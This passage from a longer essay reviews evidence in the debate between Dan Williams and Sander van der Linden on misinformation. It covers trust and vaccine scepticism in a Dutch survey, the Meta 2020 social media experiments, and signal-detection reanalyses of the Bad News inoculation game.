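Tay and colleagues also cite a study that comes closer to measuring how suppliers affect their audiences. A channel's position in the American cable line-up varies more or less randomly from place to place, and affects how much people watch it. Researchers used this variation to compare areas where people watched more or less of a channel for reasons unrelated to their politics. They found that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Demand can't easily explain this result, since viewers didn't choose the channel's position.

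Misinformation could worsen polarisation even if it deceived nobody. A Republican who recognises that a Democrat is talking nonsense may think less of Democrats, and vice versa. Epistemic vigilance doesn't prevent this, because the damage comes from spotting the falsehood.

### Trust and vaccines in the Netherlands

In an October Bluesky post, van der Linden (2025) said that he and his colleagues had tested the symptom argument. He called misinformation "a disease of its own!" and wrote that misinformation and distrust "*independently* predict vaccine denial".

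In *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, Roozenbeek, van den Berg and colleagues surveyed 1,356 people from a random sample of Dutch households. Half were parents of children under 15 and half were young adults without children. Each person judged whether 12 news headlines, six true and six false, were real. The researchers measured susceptibility to misinformation by counting correct answers. They also asked how much people trusted political institutions, health institutions and, separately, the government's handling of vaccination.

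The table gives the correlations with three outcomes, adjusted for age, sex, education, income and origin. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. It omits the signs because in every case more trust or better judgement went with less scepticism.

| | Worry about vaccine safety | Indecision about vaccinating one's child | Child missed some or all vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|
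| Judging headlines correctly | 0.29 | 0.17 | not significant |
| Trust in government on vaccination | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Trust in health institutions | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Trust in political institutions | 0.19 | not significant | 0.19 |

Van der Linden is right that susceptibility still predicted people's attitudes after the researchers took trust into account. The researchers had also expected susceptibility to matter less among people who trusted institutions, but they found no sign of this. However, "vaccine denial" overstates the result, because susceptibility did not significantly predict whether children had missed their vaccinations. That may be partly because so few had. Of the 624 parents who answered this question, 85 said their youngest child had missed any, and 22 of those children had received none.

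Trust in the government on vaccination predicted worry about safety much better than headline judgement did. Squaring the correlations suggests that this kind of trust accounts for roughly 33% of the variation in worry, and headline judgement for roughly 8%. This seems to support Williams, but the comparison overstates how well trust predicts worry, because one of the trust questions partly measures the attitude it is supposed to predict. It asked whether the government communicates honestly about vaccinations, and a parent who thinks vaccines are unsafe is likely to say no.

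The headline test measures how well people tell true news from false, not how much misinformation about vaccines they have seen or whether it changed their minds. Someone could do badly on the test without ever having seen a false claim about vaccines. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether distrust led people to believe false things, whether false beliefs led to distrust, or whether something else produced both. Roozenbeek and colleagues say they cannot establish causes.

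In a larger study, *Conspiracism and Government Distrust Predict COVID-19 Vaccine Refusal*, Zilinsky and Theocharis (2025) found a similar pattern for refusal itself. Among 19,037 people from several countries, both a tendency to believe in conspiracies and distrust of government predicted refusal. But a tendency to believe in conspiracies is not the same as exposure to misinformation, and Williams would count it among the traits that lead people to seek out false content.

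### Does social media drive the distrust?

Many people who accept that distrust matters blame social media for it. In *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think*, a newsletter companion to the Asterisk essay, Williams quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that the platforms "dissolved the mortar of trust" holding American democracy together.

In Asterisk, Williams replies first that many of the problems are old. The political scientist Joe Uscinski and his colleagues looked for a rise in conspiracy thinking in four separate analyses and found none. Polarisation has risen, but it began rising decades before Facebook, as the parties realigned over civil rights and, later, as partisan radio and cable news appeared. Between 1996 and 2016 it grew most among older Americans, who used social media least. Over four decades, dislike of rival parties fell in six of 12 wealthy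 countries, although social media spread in all of them.

Williams puts more weight on education. Highly educated professionals, who run most universities, newsrooms and public health bodies, have moved towards the Democrats, while white voters without degrees have moved towards the Republicans. Many conservatives have come to see these institutions as belonging to the other side. He adds that the platforms use the same algorithms for everyone, yet the worst problems are on the American right. This last argument is weak because the same feed could do more harm to people who already distrust institutions.

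His strongest evidence is a set of experiments that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 election. In one, described in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), the researchers showed 23,377 users less content from sources that shared their politics for three months. One of the researchers said in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* that they found no significant effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* reports that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout either.

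Another of these experiments resembles Tay's thought experiment on a small scale. Researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

*The Case Against Social Media Is Stronger Than You Think*, an essay in the Substack magazine Arachne, is a direct rebuttal of Williams. Its author says the case against the platforms "has, if anything, been understated", as quoted in *Rebuttal*, Feedbagel's short summary of the essay. Several researchers have explained why the Meta experiments don't rule out this view.

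One problem is the scale of the experiments. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* notes that changing Facebook's feed for a month and a half shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, an average of only about 0.003 every month and a half. Even if social media had caused growth at that rate, an experiment of this length could easily have missed it. The institute concludes that the experiments were too small to settle the matter, though it sees other reasons to doubt that social media has done much to polarise Americans.

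The experiments also changed what some individuals saw without changing what the people around them saw. A person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still has friends who use it, and still hears from politicians and journalists who have adapted to it. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, quotes the researchers' warning that their design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the effects of changing the whole system at once. He complains that such caveats amount to admitting that the studies don't answer the question people care about.

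Those wider effects include how the platforms influence the people who produce content. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* argues that the experiments don't address perhaps the best-supported criticism of social media, that ranking posts by engagement rewards divisive ones. If a politician becomes more aggressive because aggression gets attention, changing one voter's feed won't undo it. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, also thinks researchers have focused too much on audiences. In his view, content succeeds online partly because it serves its producers' goals, such as managing their reputations.

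Williams acknowledges some of these limits. He says the experiments were short, covered only two platforms and took place after Meta had already changed its moderation. He also mentions an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections slightly reduced polarisation. He therefore has only "moderately strong" confidence that social media is not the main driver of America's problems with truth and trust, but very high confidence that it is not the only one.

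Answering these critics better would require different kinds of evidence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining larger experiments with observational studies and models of the whole system. Williams's own account of social media needs such evidence too. *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Williams, 2025) argues that the platforms took power away from the editors and broadcasters who used to keep popular but unfashionable opinions out of public debate, and so "revealed and normalized" views that people already held. Normalising a view, unlike merely revealing it, may embolden the people who hold it and the politicians who want their votes. That would be a large effect on politics, and an experiment that alters a few thousand people's feeds for three months could not detect it.

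## Can people be vaccinated against misinformation, and what would Williams do instead?

After the Korean War ended in 1953, 21 American prisoners chose to go to China instead of returning home. Many Americans decided that the Chinese had "brainwashed" the men and that the same could happen to anyone. Williams begins his Boston Review essay on van der Linden's *Foolproof* with this scare because the idea of vaccinating people against persuasion grew out of it. He considers the scare groundless. The 21 were only about half a percent of the American prisoners, and many of them probably feared a court martial at home for collaborating with their captors.

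Williams takes this as a sign that even intense propaganda converts few people. The evidence is weaker for everyday misinformation, because persuading a soldier to abandon his country is much harder than persuading a parent to delay a vaccination.

### From brainwashing to Bad News

The psychologist William McGuire thought the prisoners were vulnerable because they had never heard communist arguments before. He tested the idea on beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question, according to the Pulitzer Center's *You Won’t Believe This* (2024), another feature from Science. One such belief was that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Counterarguments sharply weakened these beliefs, but much less so if the students had first read an essay that set out and refuted the counterarguments.

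Van der Linden revived the method in an online study of more than 2,000 people. On average they guessed that 70% of scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. When he told them the true figure was 97%, their estimates rose, but they fell back to where they started when people also saw a claim that 31,000 American scientists had signed a petition disputing the consensus. When he warned people about this kind of falsehood beforehand, their estimates still ended up at about 84%.

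Williams has little objection to warnings about specific claims. He says they may work, although the evidence is mixed. He criticises the more ambitious project that followed, in which van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek tried to protect people against misinformation on any subject by teaching them the techniques behind it. In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. The player earns a badge for each of six techniques, which van der Linden abbreviates as DEPICT: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarisation, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. People have played the game more than a million times.

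### Can people recognise a falsehood by its style?

Van der Linden calls these techniques the "DNA" of misinformation. Williams replies that whether a claim is true depends on the facts, not on its wording. For example, people can't tell whether fraud decided an election from the wording of the claim that it did.

He also argues that reliable content often uses these techniques. Newspapers try to discredit extremists, and *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people who spread misinformation. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is intensely emotional. Van der Linden describes polarisation as moving people away from the political centre, but feminists and anti-racists have done that too. And some conspiracies were real, such as senior Catholic clergy's cover-up of child abuse.

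These examples show that none of the four techniques proves a claim false, but they can still be useful clues. If emotional language is more common in false stories than in true ones, noticing it gives a reader some reason to doubt a story. The software that Lewandowsky and colleagues described relies on such differences in language. Williams also says little about trolling or impersonation. Someone who poses as a doctor online deceives people about the source of a claim, and Williams thinks people need to judge sources.

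Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell University, makes much the same objection as Williams. In a 2023 debate with van der Linden, Pennycook pointed to the New York Times front page of 24 May 2020, which listed people who had died of Covid-19 under a headline about "an incalculable loss". The page was emotional and true, and a reader sceptical about Covid might well call it manipulation. Van der Linden answered that people judge more accurately once they know several markers, and that they would be right to trust a newspaper a little less if it ran an alarmist headline. That advice is sensible when a newspaper exaggerates, but the Times wasn't exaggerating, so a reader who followed it here would have trusted an accurate report less.

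Van der Linden could say that the game teaches people to spot manipulation, whether or not the content is false. Williams replies that van der Linden promises more than this in *Foolproof*. The more modest aim also brings back the problem of the broad definition, since people who agree on the facts may disagree about which emotional appeals are manipulative.

### Detection and discrimination

The game might still help even if the clues are imperfect, and van der Linden reports that players rate false headlines as less reliable after playing. Williams objects that this measures the wrong thing. He imagines a person who sees ten headlines, five of them false, and calls all ten true before playing and all ten false afterwards. The person now detects 100% of the false headlines, up from 0%, but their discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, hasn't improved.

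Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 stories someone reads are false, and that a game leads this reader to reject an extra 10% of both the true and the false stories. The reader would avoid 5 more falsehoods but reject 95 more truths. If a quarter of the stories were false, the reader would avoid 25 more falsehoods but still reject 75 more truths. The same change would look like progress in a test with 18 false tweets and 3 true ones, the mix in a 2020 trial of Bad News, because the reader would reject an average of 1.8 more false tweets and only 0.3 more true ones.

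The two errors, believing falsehoods and doubting truths, may not do equal harm. Believing one dangerous falsehood about a medicine could do more harm than doubting a hundred true stories about sport, but doubting a true story about a medicine can be just as dangerous.

Van der Linden did try to rule out general scepticism. He and Roozenbeek included two accurate headlines in one experiment and found that players were no more likely to call them false. But the headlines said that Trump wanted to build a border wall and that Brexit would happen that year. Nearly everyone knew both in 2019, so a player could become far more suspicious and still believe them.

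The researchers also wrote the false headlines themselves, to match the techniques in the game. One said that a small group of rich bankers was manipulating the Bitcoin exchange rate. Van der Linden said they invented headlines because people might already have heard fake news stories that had actually circulated. Williams asks why the same worry didn't stop them from using famous true headlines.

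### What happened when others checked

Williams relies on Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), who reanalysed five papers by proponents of inoculation in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They used signal detection theory, a method that separates the ability to discriminate between true and false headlines from a general readiness to call things false. Participants had rated headlines on a seven-point scale. The researchers treated each point in turn as the cut-off for believing a headline and calculated the shares of true and false headlines that passed it. From these shares they calculated, in effect, how often a person would rate a random true headline above a random false one. This score stays the same if a person simply becomes harder to convince.

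Discrimination between true and false headlines rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who had played Bad News or Go Viral!, a similar game about Covid-19. It rose by 0.09 among people who had played Tetris or nothing, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. General scepticism rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among the others, a significant difference. The largest study did show better discrimination, but its true headlines were so obviously true that players had little reason to start doubting them.

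These results support Williams's suspicion that the games mainly make people more sceptical. They don't rule out a modest benefit, because the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way on the gap in discrimination.

Four teams of Canadian students then repeated the 2020 trial with more true tweets. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets by 0.51, and that players did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones.

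A trial in India had produced a much better result, with discrimination rising by 0.45 among 1,002 people. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the later set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the procedure with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them. They found no significant improvement in discrimination and no significant increase in overall scepticism. The second result counts against the critics, but a study of 150 people could easily miss a small effect of either kind.

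### Does newer evidence rescue the vaccine?

Van der Linden and his collaborators have taken the criticism seriously. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback to the game in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' figures for one of the experiments, people who only played the game became 0.35 standard deviations more sceptical and no better at discriminating. Those who also did the exercises became 0.16 more sceptical and only 0.06 better at discriminating.

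The strongest defence so far is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including van der Linden. They reanalysed 33 experiments on 37,025 people, again using signal detection theory, and concluded that games and videos both improve discrimination without making people more sceptical across the board. This directly answers Williams's complaint about the measure, and uses far more data than the 2023 reanalysis.

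The new analysis does not answer Williams's complaint about the test items. The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls its standards very high but points out that all the data come from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically clear signs of being false, adding more studies like them doesn't fix it. Stafford moved some way back towards thinking inoculation works, but still sees room for doubt, partly because an independent study in 2024 found that inoculated people were more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

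Other large reviews are less useful than their size suggests. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 people, but it measures how credible they found misleading content and whether they would share it, so it can't show whether they got better at telling true from false or just became more sceptical of everything. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious concerns about an earlier meta-analysis that the American Psychological Association had cited in a consensus statement.

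A better check is an experiment in which rival camps tested their methods side by side. Lisa Fazio of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues assigned more than 33,000 people to one of nine interventions or to none, then showed them true, false and misleading headlines. Fazio told the Pulitzer Center that inoculation was better than about half of the other interventions at discouraging people from sharing misinformation, and about as good as the rest at helping them tell true headlines from false ones. Thomas Wood, a political scientist at Ohio State University, said that all the interventions worked a little but none worked that well.

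People who take such tests know they are supposed to judge headlines, but nobody asks them to do so on social media. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) therefore built an imitation feed for *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They showed participants a 90-second video about emotional manipulation that van der Linden's team had tested and that companies have already shown to large audiences. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of posts that researchers had written to test for emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the feed included other manipulative techniques or consisted of real tweets.

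Wang and colleagues measured attention and sharing, not whether people could tell truth from falsehood, so their results don't contradict the 33-experiment analysis. Together, the two studies suggest that people can learn what inoculation teaches and then fail to use it. Williams's charge that inoculation merely breeds suspicion now looks too strong, but there is better support for his doubt that success in these experiments means protection against real misinformation.

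On Williams's account, a small group of people also seek out misinformation because they like its message, whereas nobody wants to catch a virus. These people have little reason to play a game that would make misinformation less appealing, and if they did play, they might use what they learned to dismiss reliable news. Headline tests can't settle this problem.

### Williams's remedies

In Boston Review, Williams calls instead for "more trustworthy institutions that can win people's confidence" and for action on the conditions, including polarisation and inequality, that make people want partisan and conspiratorial content. He told Nautilus that people would have less motive to put group loyalty before accuracy if they belonged to communities that cut across political lines and disliked outsiders less.

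Williams expects little from fact-checking because people who distrust official sources are likely to distrust fact-checkers too. He also thinks censoring posts may backfire by confirming these people's suspicion that someone is hiding something.

Three psychologists at the University of Western Australia, Ullrich Ecker, Toby Prike and Li Qian Tay, are more hopeful. Writing for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, they recommend correcting false claims in some detail and offering another explanation. If a vaccine didn't cause someone's symptom, for example, people want to know what did. They also advise repeating the correction, because people forget it, and repeating the falsehood no more than necessary.

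They also recommend inoculation, though they say it needs more research. They say people who learn how a climate argument cherry-picks evidence tend to be somewhat better protected against cherry-picked arguments about vaccines. Williams thinks cherry-picking is hard to spot because each fact is true and the selection is hidden. Both can be right, since readers may be able to notice selective evidence in an argument even if they can't detect it from a single accurate news story.

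They partly concede Williams's point when they advise that a correction should come from a source the audience already trusts. But this advice also makes the problem more manageable than he suggests, because a health department that some parents distrust can ask their family doctors to speak to them, without first restoring faith in government.

Some evidence suggests that corrections work even on committed believers. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* is a meta-analysis of experiments on 27,996 people. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, checking the specific claims in a conspiracy theory tended to work better than promoting general scepticism. This counts against Williams's low hopes for fact-checking but supports his worry about teaching people to be suspicious. However, the results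 varied widely, and some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs.

Williams has no comparable trials of his own remedy, and it would be hard to run any. Governments have long been trying to reduce inequality for reasons unrelated to misinformation, and parties that win votes by stirring up hostility have little incentive to stop. More trustworthy institutions might not win much trust, at least not quickly, if partisan broadcasters keep telling their audiences that the institutions lie. The remedy also doesn't help an official who has to deal with a false rumour today.

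The most practical part of his proposal is what institutions can do themselves. Health officials can stop telling noble lies and admit what they don't know, and statisticians can refuse to draw conclusions from missing records. These steps require little effort and are worth taking even if they persuade no conspiracy theorists. They would also benefit fact-checking.

Van der Linden agrees that teaching individuals is not enough. He told the Pulitzer Center that society will also need "hard, structural solutions". He was talking about social media companies, whose business model he dislikes, whereas Williams mainly wants universities, newsrooms and public bodies to change.

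### Why the virus picture is popular

Williams ends his essay by suggesting that so many people accept the comparison with a virus, which he considers poor, because it suits them. It is apolitical, because it attributes conflict to factual mistakes instead of clashing interests and identities, so that opponents need only education. It is technocratic, because it makes experts responsible for protecting the public. And it is simple, because it implies that the threat is easy to identify and has a matching remedy. Mercier similarly told Undark that people like to hear that their opponents watch the wrong television channel, because the alternative is that those opponents want fundamentally different things.

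This is the marketplace of rationalisations again, with worried, well-educated people as the customers. It may well explain why the picture of misinformation as a virus spread, but it has no bearing on whether the picture is true, since a convenient belief can also be correct. Critics could likewise say that Williams's argument is welcome to anyone who already resents experts, and that wouldn't refute him either.
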